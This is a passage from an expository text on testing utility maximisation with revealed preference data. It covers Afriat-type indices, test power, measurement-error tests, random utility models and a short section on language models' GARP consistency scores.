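Lanier and Quah define each index using a loss function, which measures how badly a particular utility function fits the record of purchases. The index is the lowest loss that continuous, increasing utility functions can reach or approach. For the Afriat index, the loss is the fraction by which the tester must shrink the budgets before every purchase is optimal under a given utility function. Lanier and Quah prove that for this loss and three others, including Varian's, typically no such function reaches the lowest value.

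Record C shows why. One utility function fits when the tester shrinks the budgets to 94 per cent, and another fits at 94.9 per cent, but none fits at exactly 95 per cent. Both budgets are then 9.50. At the second purchase the first bundle costs exactly 9.50, so the second bundle must be at least as good as the first. But at the first purchase the second bundle costs only 8, so the first bundle must be strictly better. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.05 without reaching it. Record A is an exception because its two links are equally strong. At 80 per cent each bundle need only be at least as good as the other, and the function min{2b + c, b + 2c}, for b kilos of bread and c of cheese, achieves the lowest possible loss.

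Lanier and Quah argue that the researcher can still infer some of the shopper's preferences. They call one bundle robustly preferred to another if there is some utility function such that every function fitting at least as well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. In record C, every function with a loss below 0.2 ranks the first bundle above the second, because the second bundle costs less than the shrunken budget, which is still more than 8. The first bundle is therefore robustly preferred, even though there is no best-fitting function. The relation is transitive, and a researcher can compute it for the Afriat and Varian losses. For some narrower classes of utility function, such as expected utility with risk aversion, some losses always have a best-fitting function.

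Lanier and Quah also prove that no index can be both continuous and accurate. A continuous index never jumps when the data change slightly, and an accurate one gives a perfect score exactly when the record satisfies GARP. In their example, a consumer buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. When she bought (4, 4), the other bundle cost 9. When she bought (2, 5), the other bundle cost exactly 12, so the record violates GARP. If she had bought slightly less of the first good and slightly more of the second on the first occasion, still spending 12, that bundle would have cost slightly more than 12 on the second occasion, and there would be no violation. An accurate index has to jump between these two records. The Afriat index gives both a perfect 1, because shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the violation.

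The Houtman–Maks index is accurate but not continuous, and Andrews (2026) observes in *Revealed Rationality* that the same is true of money pump indices. The Afriat index can give a perfect score of 1 to a record that violates GARP, but this flaw matters little in practice. Lanier and Quah show that an arbitrarily small change to any such record makes it satisfy GARP. Andrews proves that if an experimenter draws prices at random from continuous distributions and people spend their whole budgets, exact ties have probability zero, so a score of 1 means that the record satisfies GARP.

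### Would a random chooser have passed?

To calculate the power of a test, the tester has to say how the person might choose if she isn't maximising utility. Gary Becker suggested in 1962 that economists consider consumers who pick a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. Stephen Bronars used this random choice as a benchmark for GARP in 1987. Crawford and De Rock say his approach is still the most popular.

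A shopper who picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in record A has a 1/9 chance of violating GARP. At prices (2, 1), with 10 to spend, she can buy at most 5 kilos of bread. Her bundle costs less than 10 at the other week's prices only if it has more than 3⅓ kilos of bread, which is true of a third of the budget line. By symmetry, the same is true of a third of the other line. She violates GARP only if both choices fall in these thirds, and the probability of that is 1/3 × 1/3. She therefore passes eight times out of nine, so a pass is weak evidence that someone maximises utility. Adding budgets makes the test more demanding because every pair of budgets that cross is another opportunity for a violation, and 25 budgets make 300 pairs.

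Forgiving mistakes makes a test easier to pass, even for someone choosing at random. In one of the consistency tests in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices pass 9 per cent of the time if the tester allows no errors, 26 per cent if she allows one and 41 per cent if she allows two.

Random choice is a convenient benchmark, but few people shop that way. A shopper can violate GARP in record A's budgets only if she spends more than two-thirds of her money on the more expensive good each time. If everyone in the sample spends about half on each good, the test is unlikely to find a violation, whether or not they maximise utility. Andreoni and co-authors (2013) proposed drawing the benchmark choices from those made by people in the data. They also proposed an index for records that pass, which measures how much the budgets would have to change to produce a violation. In record B,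 the shopper spent 5 on her second bundle when the first would have cost 9. Her budgets would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 before her choices formed a cycle, so the test was not sensitive.

Reinhard Selten suggested in 1991 judging a theory by its pass rate r minus its area a, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied this to GARP. Their area is the share of all the ways of spending the budgets that would satisfy GARP, which equals the probability that a random chooser passes. For the two budgets in record A, the area is 8/9. If 95 out of 100 shoppers passed, the Selten measure would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, barely above the zero expected from random choice. Crawford and De Rock point out that other axioms would justify combining the two numbers differently, but a pass rate still means little without the area.

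### How many purchases are enough?

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) assumes only that the consumer's purchases respond smoothly to prices and income, so a small change in the budget can change the bundle by at most a known multiple of that change. This assumption replaces the choice of a single alternative to utility maximisation, such as random choice. The tester draws budgets at random and records what the consumer buys.

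With enough budgets, any smooth rule that reproduces a consumer's recorded purchases must also be close to the rule she really follows, including at budgets the tester never drew. So if her real rule is, on average, more than some distance ε from every utility maximiser's rule, none of those rules can reproduce her purchases, and the test rejects. Gauthier and colleagues use this to relate the number of purchases, the distance ε and the test's power, so a researcher can fix any two and calculate a guarantee for the third.

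The guarantee can require a very large number of purchases. Leaving aside logarithms, the number in Gauthier and colleagues' formula grows as 1/ε raised to the power of the number of goods plus three. With four goods, detecting a departure half as large could take 2⁷, or 128, times as many purchases. This is an upper bound, and a researcher might manage with far fewer. To use the formula, the researcher also needs to know how smooth the consumer's behaviour is, which is hard to find out. Gauthier and colleagues present their theorems mainly as proof that such guarantees exist.

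Their simulations give a better idea of what happens in practice. They took 500 consumers with standard utility functions over four goods and distorted their purchases by amounts from 0.02 to 0.25, in a way that no utility function could explain. They looked for the smallest number of purchases at which a test caught the distortion 90 per cent of the time. Both tests they tried caught large distortions easily. For small distortions, the test of utility maximisation needed large samples, even though the simulated prices varied more than prices usually do in real data. The test of expected utility needed only modest samples, because that theory allows far fewer patterns of choice.

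A pass proves less when there are more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the area of GARP (the share of possible choices that satisfy it) approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their simplest example, with two budgets, the area rises from 0.82 with two goods to about 0.95 with three.

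Their argument starts from the fact that at least one link in a cycle must be hard to satisfy. That link compares two occasions, and prices relative to the shopper's spending were higher on the first, averaged over the goods. She could have afforded the second occasion's bundle on the first only if she had concentrated her spending on goods whose prices didn't follow that average. If she spreads her money at random over many goods, this is very unlikely, for the same reason that a thousand coin tosses almost never come up 70 per cent heads.

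Random choices often pass GARP even with ordinary numbers of goods. Crawford and Tian calibrated simulated prices to grocery purchases by 2,100 households in Denver. With 10 purchases, a random chooser passes more than 90 per cent of the time once there are 9 goods. With 50 purchases, she passes 95 per cent of the time once there are 20 goods. Real shoppers don't spread their money evenly over everything in the shop, so these figures measure how restrictive GARP is, not how often households would fail it. Still, a researcher who tests weekly shopping with dozens of products should expect nearly everyone to pass.

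Testing a stronger theory restores some of the power. Preferences are separable if the goods fall into groups, such as food and clothing, and a shopper's ranking of the goods within one group doesn't depend on what she buys from the others. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, the area is 0.9996 for utility maximisation alone. It falls to at most 0.73 if the tester also requires separability into three groups of eight, and to at most 0.07 with six groups of four. But someone who fails this stricter test may still be maximising utility, with preferences that aren't separable.

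### What people score

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of many goods by using only two. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), Andreoni and Miller asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and another person. A token could be worth more to one of them than to the other, so the exchange rates worked like prices. Most of the students faced eight budgets, and a smaller group faced eleven. Only 18 students violated GARP at all, and all but 3 had an Afriat index of at least 0.95, so a utility function can describe generosity.

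In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014) gave a harder test to a broader group, 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each made 25 choices, dividing a budget between two accounts that were equally likely to be the one that paid out. The average Afriat index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to make the choices consistent. Younger, richer and better educated people scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This correlation doesn't show that consistent choices make people richer.

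The two studies differ in task, participants and number of budgets, so the gap between them doesn't mean that people are more consistent about giving than about risk. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collected average scores from comparable experiments with people. These averages ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for choices about risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for choices about sharing.

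People who do well on GARP often fail tests of stricter theories. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) asked Californian students and a general sample of US adults to divide tokens between bets on events whose probabilities they didn't know, such as the future price of a stock. They used simulations to choose the 20 budgets in each task so that the tests would be powerful. Most people satisfied GARP, but the vast majority failed the test of subjective expected utility, in which the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

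If the Afriat index measures something lasting about a person, she should get a similar score when she takes the test again. Scores are likely to be very noisy, since one bad pair of choices in 25 can lower a score from 1 to 0.8. *Behavioral Biases Are Temporally Stable* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) measured 25 biases, including GARP violations, in the same US adults three years apart. People's rankings across the whole set were moderately stable, and more so after correcting for measurement error. Scores can also change because the person has changed. In a randomised trial in Malawi (Kim et al., 2018), girls who had received a year of financial support for secondary school made more consistent choices four years later than girls who had not. So a score probably reflects the person as well as the day of the test, but one session is a shaky basis for ranking two people whose scores are close.

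### The same budgets for language models

Researchers have given the same tasks to language models, which usually do at least as well as people. Wang and colleagues ran 25 two-good budgets 100 times on each of four models from 2024 and early 2025. In choices about risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both had an average Afriat index of 1.000, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.980 and 0.953. When all 25 questions came in one prompt instead of one at a time, Qwen's score fell to 0.739 and Llama's to 0.841, while the two large models' scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as, say, a mathematician made no significant difference to its score, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models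 choose from short menus of investments. The models ranked the options almost perfectly transitively, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it. A model can also easily get a high score on two goods without weighing anything up. If it always puts half its points on each good, it scores a perfect 1, because someone maximising the product of the two quantities would make the same choices. Andrews suggests that richer tests may be more demanding, and that they are practical because models can answer far more questions than people can. Such tests would need the extra questions, since Crawford and Tian's result implies that adding goods without adding budgets makes GARP easier to pass.

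## Why do recording errors and slips make a utility maximiser fail?

For example, a consumer with an income of 10 might always spend half on bread and half on cheese. This maximises the product of the two quantities, so her true purchases satisfy GARP, but the tester's records might be slightly wrong. Bread comes first in each pair.

| Prices | True bundle | Recorded bundle | Its cost | Cost of the other recorded bundle |
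|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (5.3, 4.7) | 10 | 9.98 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | (5.56, 4.55) | (4.9, 5.08) | 10 | 9.94 |

Her actual purchases contain no preference cycle. When she bought the second bundle, the first would have cost exactly 10, so she revealed a weak preference for the second. When she bought the first, the second would have cost about 10.10, which she could not afford. In the recorded data, however, the bundle she rejected costs slightly less each time than the one she chose, so the data violate GARP, with an Afriat index of about 0.998.

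The two budget lines cross at (5, 5). The record violates GARP whenever it shows more than 5 kilos of bread the first time and less than 5 the second. She actually bought exactly 5 and then 5.56, so a false violation appears if the record overstates the first amount at all and understates the second by more than 0.56. If the errors in bread follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a kilo, and she always spends 10, this happens about 7 per cent of the time. With errors half as large, it happens less than 1 per cent of the time. But a long record contains many pairs of purchases, and one false violation is enough to fail the test. Errors can also hide a real violation, as they would if we swapped the true and recorded bundles in the table.

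The recorded quantities in the second row are off by about 12 per cent, yet the index is almost perfect. Suppose the consumer had actually bought (4.9, 5.08) by mistake. She could have been just as well off with about 9.93 to spend, so the mistake would have wasted only 0.7 per cent of her money. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argues that economists should care about this kind of loss, since nobody optimises exactly and with enough data a statistical test will reject even someone who nearly does. That is a good reason to report the Afriat index, but the index doesn't show how often a true maximiser with noisy records would score below a given threshold.

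### Where the errors come from

Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, review the evidence of measurement error in three kinds of data, including household surveys. These surveys usually ask how much people spent. Researchers divide the answer by a price index to get a quantity, so a mistake in either number ends up in the quantity. In one US panel survey, measurement error accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the variation in consumption growth, according to an estimate they cite.

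When households scan their shopping at home, about 90 per cent of the records show the right quantity but only about half show the right price, partly because the company running the panel sometimes fills in a shop's price and misses the customer's discount. In the laboratory, the computer records exactly where the subject clicked, but she may have missed the point she was aiming for or misread the graph.

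A very small error can make a utility maximiser fail the test. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, reanalyses an experiment in which 38 long-term hospital patients earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy. The original experimenters noted that, for at least five of the patients, an error of a single token could account for a violation.

### Varian's smallest correction

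In 1985 Varian proposed a way to ask whether errors could explain a failure. It has three steps:

1. Find the smallest correction to the recorded quantities that makes them satisfy the test. Express each change as a fraction of the recorded quantity, square it, and add up the squares. Call the smallest possible total S.
2. Assume that the true errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The sum of their squares, divided by σ², then follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard distribution whose shape depends on how many quantities there are.
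3. Reject utility maximisation if S/σ² is larger than a value that this distribution exceeds only 5 per cent of the time.

The third step works because a maximiser's true purchases satisfy the test, so replacing the recorded purchases with the true ones is one of the possible corrections. S is the smallest sum of squared corrections, so it can't exceed the sum of the squared true errors. If S is implausibly large, the true errors must have been at least as implausible.

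For the record above, the tester can lower both quantities in the first bundle by 0.1 per cent and raise both in the second by just over 0.1 per cent. The second bundle then costs slightly more than the first at prices (1, 1), which removes the violation. S is about 0.000004. With four quantities the 5 per cent value is 9.49, so the tester rejects only if she believes that σ is below √(0.000004/9.49), or about 0.065 per cent, an accuracy that hardly any real records reach.

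The correction is far smaller than the errors that caused the violation, because the method picks the nearest consistent record, which needn't be the true one. If the tester also requires spending to stay the same on each occasion, the smallest correction moves the second bundle to about (5, 5), although the consumer really bought (5.56, 4.55). Kočoska, Eberhard and colleagues (2009), in *Numerical simulations of techniques related to utility function and price elasticity estimators*, tried a version of this method on simulated consumers who, like ours, spend fixed shares of their budgets. When the errors were tiny, the method made almost no correction, and they suggest that GARP probably still held.

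Lemberg and Wongcharupan (1998), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Cost Minimization and Efficiency*, used Varian's method to test whether farmers minimise costs, with 107 yearly records from Kansas wheat farms. A farm violates cost minimisation if another farm produced at least as much wheat with inputs that would have cost less at the first farm's prices. In 83 per cent of the records, they found at least one violation. Errors could explain the violations only if their standard deviation was at least 35 per cent. Lemberg and Wongcharupan would accept at most 10 per cent, so they rejected cost minimisation. But they had no data on labour, and a farm that seems to overspend on machinery may be saving on workers. Allowing for errors in the recorded inputs does not correct for a missing input.

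The method's weakness is that the tester has to supply σ. Lemberg and Wongcharupan took their 10 per cent from earlier agricultural studies. For the wheat farms, 20 or 30 per cent would have given the same result, but the choice of σ determines the result when the critical value is close to the plausible size of the errors. The method also assumes independent normal errors, which is awkward because revealed preference tests are appealing for not requiring the tester to assume any particular form.

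Some researchers have avoided the assumption by computing the smallest correction and rejecting utility maximisation if it looks too big. Aguiar and Kashaev point out that a threshold chosen this way does not control how often the test rejects someone who does maximise utility. Dembo argues more broadly that minimising the distance to a rational data set has no statistical foundation, and shows that the Afriat, Varian and Houtman–Maks indices all fail basic requirements of statistical robustness.

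### A test that doesn't need the size of the errors

Aguiar and Kashaev's own test, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2021, replaces σ with an assumption about averages. It requires records from many people and checks whether everyone in the population could be a maximiser, even if their tastes differ widely.

Let c be a recorded bundle, c\* the true bundle and w = c − c\* the error. The hypothesis is that each person's true bundles satisfy the Afriat inequalities, with person-specific utility levels and marginal utilities of money (the λs).

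On its own this can't be tested, because for any record there are errors that would make it consistent.

The tester restricts the average error with a condition that suits the data. In a survey, the condition might be that people report their total spending correctly on average, so that the error in total spending, p_t·w_t, averages zero across households in each period. Some households may then report too much and others too little, and all of them may overstate spending on food if they understate spending on clothing by the same amount. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, independent or of a known size.

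The tester looks for errors that meet both requirements. For each household, a computer draws many possible true records and keeps only those that satisfy the inequalities. Each record kept implies a set of errors. The tester then tries to weight the draws so that the average error across all households is zero. There are infinitely many ways to do this weighting, but a 2014 theorem by Susanne Schennach reduces the search to one family, in which a draw with error g gets a weight proportional to exp(γg). If any distribution of errors can satisfy the condition, some member of this family can satisfy it or come arbitrarily close. The tester therefore only has to search over γ, which has one number for each condition on the averages.

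**Compare what is left with chance.** Let h be the average error that remains, as a list with one entry per condition, and Ω its estimated variance across households. The test statistic is the smallest value, over all γ, of

n · h′ Ω⁻¹ h,

where n is the number of households. With a single condition this is n times the squared average error divided by its variance. The tester rejects if the statistic exceeds the 5 per cent value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per condition. In large samples, this happens at most 5 per cent of the time if everyone is a maximiser and the condition on the averages holds.

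The result applies to the population. The test can't identify which households are inconsistent, and it can't distinguish people who maximise exactly from people who come arbitrarily close.

### Spanish households

Aguiar and Kashaev first applied the test to a Spanish survey that recorded what 185 single people and 2,004 couples spent on 17 categories of goods, with each household covered for four quarters between 1985 and 1997. They tested exponential discounting, which is a stricter theory than utility maximisation. It assumes that a household has the same utility function every quarter, discounts the future at a constant rate, and can save and borrow. Once prices are adjusted for interest, an extra unit of money must be worth the same in every quarter, so the λs in the inequalities can no longer be chosen freely.

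The exact version of this test, which assumes perfect records, rejected 84.3 per cent of the single people and 89.8 per cent of the couples. The new test, which assumes that reported total spending is right on average, did not reject exponential discounting for the single people (a statistic of 6.5 against a critical value of 9.5), but firmly rejected it for the couples (a statistic of 71).

A simulation shows that errors alone could produce rejection rates like these in the exact test. Aguiar and Kashaev simulated 2,000 consumers who followed the theory perfectly, then changed each recorded quantity by up to 3 per cent. The exact test rejected 79.4 per cent of them when they didn't discount the future at all, and 53 per cent when their discount rates varied. The new test wrongly rejected the simulated population in only 1.2 per cent of a thousand repetitions. These consumers were easy for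 the exact test to reject, though. Given the range of utility functions they were drawn from, half of them would cut their purchases of a good by only about 0.2 per cent if its price rose by 10 per cent, and errors of up to 3 per cent can easily hide a response that small.

The contrast between single people and couples is harder to interpret. Aguiar and Kashaev attribute it to couples combining two people's preferences. If one partner is more patient than the other, their joint choices can look inconsistent over time even when each partner is consistent, and a version of the test that allows for two people does not reject the couples. But there were almost eleven times as many couples as single people, and the test statistic is multiplied by the number of households. Dividing the statistic by that number gives 0.035 for both groups. If the survey had included only 185 couples with the same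 average misfit, the statistic would have been about 6.6 and the test would not have rejected them either. The single people may be consistent, or they may be as inconsistent as the couples but too few for the test to detect it.

The result also depends on the condition placed on the errors. When Aguiar and Kashaev required the quantities of each good, instead of total spending, to be right on average, the test strongly rejected exponential discounting. They take this as a reason to base the condition on evidence about the errors. Nobody had checked the Spanish survey answers against official registers, so their evidence for the spending condition comes mainly from Denmark and Sweden, where average spending in surveys matches the registers.

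### Slipping hands and misread prices

The second application was an experiment by Ahn and co-authors (2014), in which 154 subjects each made 50 choices. In each choice, the subject divided a budget of 100 tokens among three assets, only one of which would pay out. Subjects used a mouse or the arrow keys to pick a point on a three-dimensional graph. Only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP exactly.

Aguiar and Kashaev considered two explanations. In the first, the subject sees the prices correctly and knows which bundle she wants, but her hand slips and the computer records a different point on the budget. They assumed that these slips average zero across subjects for each asset in each round. In the second, she misreads the graph and picks the best bundle for the prices she thinks she sees. They assumed that the prices people perceive are right on average for each asset in each round.

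With 50 rounds and three assets, the test has 150 conditions and a critical value of 179.6. It rejects the hypothesis that subjects maximise utility but slip when making their choices (statistic 299.1), but does not reject the hypothesis that they maximise utility and misread the prices (17.9). Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that misperception is probably the main source of error in experiments of this kind.

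That conclusion may be too strong. A chi-squared variable with 150 degrees of freedom averages 150, so a value of 17.9 suggests that the condition on perceived prices was very easy to meet. The guarantee about false rejections also holds only for large samples, and there were nearly as many conditions as subjects. The experiment does show that the two explanations are not interchangeable, and that a tester who allows only for slips may call people irrational when they have merely misread a graph.

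### How much can errors excuse?

A flexible model of errors can excuse a great deal. Suppose that everyone in a large population produces record A, apparently buying (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). These purchases could still come from maximisers whose slips average zero:

| | Bought at prices (2, 1) | Bought at prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people meant to buy | (5, 0) | (4, 3) |
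| The other half meant to buy | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |

Each half satisfies GARP, and the averages match the record exactly, so a condition on averages alone doesn't rule out this explanation. The explanation is absurd, though, because everyone would have to miss by a kilo of one good and two of the other and still end up with the same bundle.

Aguiar and Kashaev reply that their conditions can fail, and they construct data that no permitted errors could explain. The same budgets provide an example. A shopper who satisfies GARP must intend to buy no more than 3⅓ kilos of the more expensive good on at least one of the two occasions, and she can't afford more than 5 on the other, so her intended total is at most 8⅓. If everyone's record shows 4.5 kilos both times, the average recorded total is 9, which slips that average zero can't explain.

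They also measured the test's power by simulating couples whose members discounted the future differently. With 2,000 couples, the test rejected exponential discounting 32 per cent of the time in one design and 72 per cent in another. With 3,000 couples, the figures rose to 69 and 97 per cent. Both samples are much larger than the 185 single people in the Spanish survey.

Aguiar and Kashaev attribute low power to the data, not the method, since no test can make up for records that are too poor to settle the question. The remedy is to learn more about the errors and add that information to the test, which can also handle limits on the size of individual errors. For instance, if the tester knew that nobody's slip exceeded half a kilo of the more expensive good, record A could not be reconciled with utility maximisation.

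For laboratory choices, some of this knowledge comes from *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019). Subjects clicked on a target on a budget line, with no choice to make, and in a separate task found a point from its coordinates. Aguiar and Kashaev analysed these data and found that the misses averaged close to zero in the first task and that the errors showed no clear bias in the second. These results support both of their conditions only modestly, because about 25 subjects were too few to detect a small bias, and because Aguiar and Kashaev had to infer how people perceive prices from how they read coordinates.

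Kurtz-David and colleagues attribute a substantial part of inconsistent choice to variability in how the brain computes value. They found that the severity of the inconsistency in each choice was correlated with activity in brain regions that also track the value of the chosen bundle. Someone with this kind of noise could read every price correctly and click where she intended, and still choose differently the next time because the bundles' values seemed different to her.

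## Can changing tastes account for inconsistent choices?

A shopper whose tastes change from week to week can buy what she likes best each time and still fail GARP. The random utility model attributes all inconsistency to such changes. It assumes that a utility function is drawn at random before each choice and that she maximises it without error. Aguiar and Kashaev's tests instead attribute inconsistency to errors in the records, in how she carries out her choices or in how she perceives prices.

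Any single record of purchases passes the test if the utility function can change every week, so the tester needs to know how often people choose each option from each menu (the set of options on offer). These frequencies can come from one person who faces the same menu many times or from many people who each face it once. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, points out that the model covers both cases, because the random draw of a utility function can represent changes in one person's tastes or differences between people.

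What makes the model testable is that the odds of drawing each utility function must be the same for every menu.

### Regularity

Let ρ(a, A) be the probability of choosing option a from menu A. If we ignore ties, only the ranking matters, so ρ(a, A) is the total probability of the rankings that put a above everything else in A. Let B be a larger menu that contains all of A.

1. Any ranking that puts a first in B also puts a first in A.
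2. So the rankings that put a first in A are at least as probable in total, and ρ(a, B) ≤ ρ(a, A).

This property is called regularity. Adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one.

Here is a café's record that breaks it. Each row shows the share of customers who order each drink.

| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Tea, cocoa | 0.7 | | 0.3 |
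| Coffee, cocoa | | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

When the café adds cocoa to a menu of tea and coffee, tea's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5. No mixture of tastes can produce this. Only customers who rank cocoa first, tea second and coffee third order tea from the first menu but not from the last, so their share would have to be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is impossible. The same subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings. The last column shows what the shares would be if tea had 0.6 and coffee 0.4 on the first menu.

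| Ranking, best first | Share in the café's record | Share if tea had 0.6 on the first menu |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa, tea, coffee | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cocoa, coffee, tea | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Coffee, tea, cocoa | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coffee, cocoa, tea | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tea, coffee, cocoa | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tea, cocoa, coffee | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last column, no share is negative, the shares add up to 1, and customers with these rankings would produce the altered record exactly.

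### The exact test when every menu is on record

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the general form of this subtraction, known as a Block–Marschak polynomial:

BM(a, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| ρ(a, B), summed over all menus B that contain A.

The sum adds ρ(a, B) when B has an even number of options outside A, and subtracts it when the number is odd. Under random utility, the result is the probability of a ranking in which a beats everything else in A and loses to everything outside A, so it can't be negative. According to *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), Block and Marschak proved this, and Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, that some random utility model fits the record if none of the polynomials is negative.

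With three options, these conditions are equivalent to regularity, but with four they require more. Suppose half the customers choose tea when the only alternative is coffee. Tea's share falls to 40 per cent if the café adds either cocoa or juice, and to 20 per cent if it adds both. This satisfies regularity for tea, because its share never rises when a drink is added. But when both are added, tea should lose only the customers who would have chosen it over coffee but prefer cocoa or juice. Since tea loses 10 points when either drink is added alone, these customers make up at most 20 per cent of the total, and tea should keep at least 30 per cent. The polynomial for tea on the menu of tea and coffee is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

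### The exact test when some menus are missing

Testing the Block–Marschak conditions requires choice data from every menu, and ten options make 1,013 menus of at least two options. McFadden and Richter found a condition that can be tested with data from any set of menus.

Suppose the café offers only two drinks at a time. Customers choose tea over coffee 70 per cent of the time, coffee over cocoa 70 per cent of the time, and cocoa over tea 70 per cent of the time. Regularity can't be tested here, because none of these menus contains another. But any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority choices, because the three together form a cycle. If changing tastes explained the choices, the three probabilities could therefore add up to at most 2, but they add up to 2.1.

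If each majority were 60 per cent, the total would be 1.8 and the record would pass the test. So someone whose usual choices form a cycle, like the stamp collector with her three stamps, may still have a consistent ranking each time she chooses.

McFadden and Richter's axiom of revealed stochastic preference generalises this argument. It applies to any list of events of the form "the choice from this menu is one of these options", with repeats allowed. The sum of the events' probabilities must not exceed the largest number of events on the list that a single ranking can satisfy. A random utility model fits the record if and only if this holds for every list.

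Stoye's one-paragraph proof represents the record as a row of probabilities and each ranking as a similar row, with a 1 for the option it picks from each menu and a 0 for the others. The record fits random utility if its row is a weighted average of the rankings' rows. If it isn't, a standard result in geometry guarantees that the entries can be weighted to give the record a higher total than any ranking. Some of these weights may be negative, but the tester can make them all positive by adding the same constant to each. This raises every total equally, because each menu's entries add up to 1. The tester can then adjust the weights slightly to make them fractions and scale those up to whole numbers. A weight of 3 on an entry is the same as listing that event three times, so the weights form a list that violates the axiom.

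However, there are infinitely many lists. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) shows that many of the resulting inequalities are redundant. A finite set of them is always enough, but Stoye notes that identifying that set is generally computationally prohibitive.

### From menus to budgets

A budget contains infinitely many bundles, so the tester can't treat each bundle as a separate option. Kitamura and Stoye (2016) solve this in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* by dividing each budget line into patches. All the bundles in a patch are affordable under the same other budgets, so choosing any of them reveals the same preferences.

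The budgets in record A give the buyer 10 to spend, first at prices (2, 1) and then at prices (1, 2). The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ kilos of the more expensive good. The crossing divides each line into two patches, so there are four ways to choose one patch from each line. Someone who buys more than 3⅓ kilos of the more expensive good both times violates GARP. The other three combinations are the rational choice types.

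A population of maximisers is a mixture of these three types. Nobody in it buys mostly the more expensive good on both occasions, so the share who do at the first prices and the share who do at the second can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If the shares were 60 and 50 per cent, at least 10 per cent of people would be inconsistent.

The test doesn't require observing anyone twice, so it can use repeated cross-sections, which are surveys that question different households each year. But it can then miss inconsistent people. If both shares are 40 per cent, the data pass, even if the same people make up both groups and every one of them violates GARP. Random utility can't explain a population in which everyone produces record A, because both shares would be 100 per cent, but slips that average zero could.

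With more budgets, the tester also has to check for longer cycles. In an example with three goods and three budgets, each budget has four patches, and 25 of the 64 possible combinations are rational. Comparing the budgets two at a time would miss cycles that run through all three, as the weak axiom did with the apples, bread and cheese.

Kitamura and Stoye then find the mixture of rational types that comes closest to the observed shares. Their test statistic is the squared distance between the two, multiplied by the sample size. They resample the data many times to judge whether the statistic is larger than chance alone would produce.

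### British households

Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, using 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child. They divided spending into three, four or five broad goods and tested blocks of seven or eight consecutive years. The longest list of rational types had 336,467 entries. Because households spend different amounts, Kitamura and Stoye first had to estimate what people would buy at each year's median spending, and to correct for the possibility that tastes affect total spending.

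The estimated shares usually didn't match any mixture of rational types exactly, but the mismatch was never statistically significant. Across 75 tests, the lowest p-value (the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the model is true) was 0.13.

Many of the mismatches were tiny. In the block for 1984 to 1991, two shares that should have totalled at most 1 came to 1.006. When two years' budgets are nearly the same, the people who count towards the second share are roughly those who didn't count towards the first. The true total is then just below 1, and sampling error often pushes the estimate above 1.

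Kitamura and Stoye acknowledge that this pattern raises questions about the test's power. In their simulations with three budgets, the test detected one departure from random utility 33 per cent of the time with 100 observations per budget and 98 per cent of the time with 1,000. The survey had 715 to 1,509 observations a year, so the test could probably have detected a departure of that size, though not necessarily a smaller one. The test also assumes that the distribution of tastes across the population stays the same, although *Revealed Price Preference* explains that individual households' tastes may change. This assumption is only approximately true over seven or eight years.

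### Why the computation is hard

Thirteen options can be ranked in about 6.2 billion ways, and 25 in about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The standard method, due to Smeulders and co-authors (2021), avoids listing every ranking by starting with a few and repeatedly adding the one that would most improve the fit, but finding that ranking can take a long time. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, prove that deciding whether a random utility model fits a record is NP-hard. They also make the test much faster for moderately large problems by using two other ways to describe the set of records that pass.

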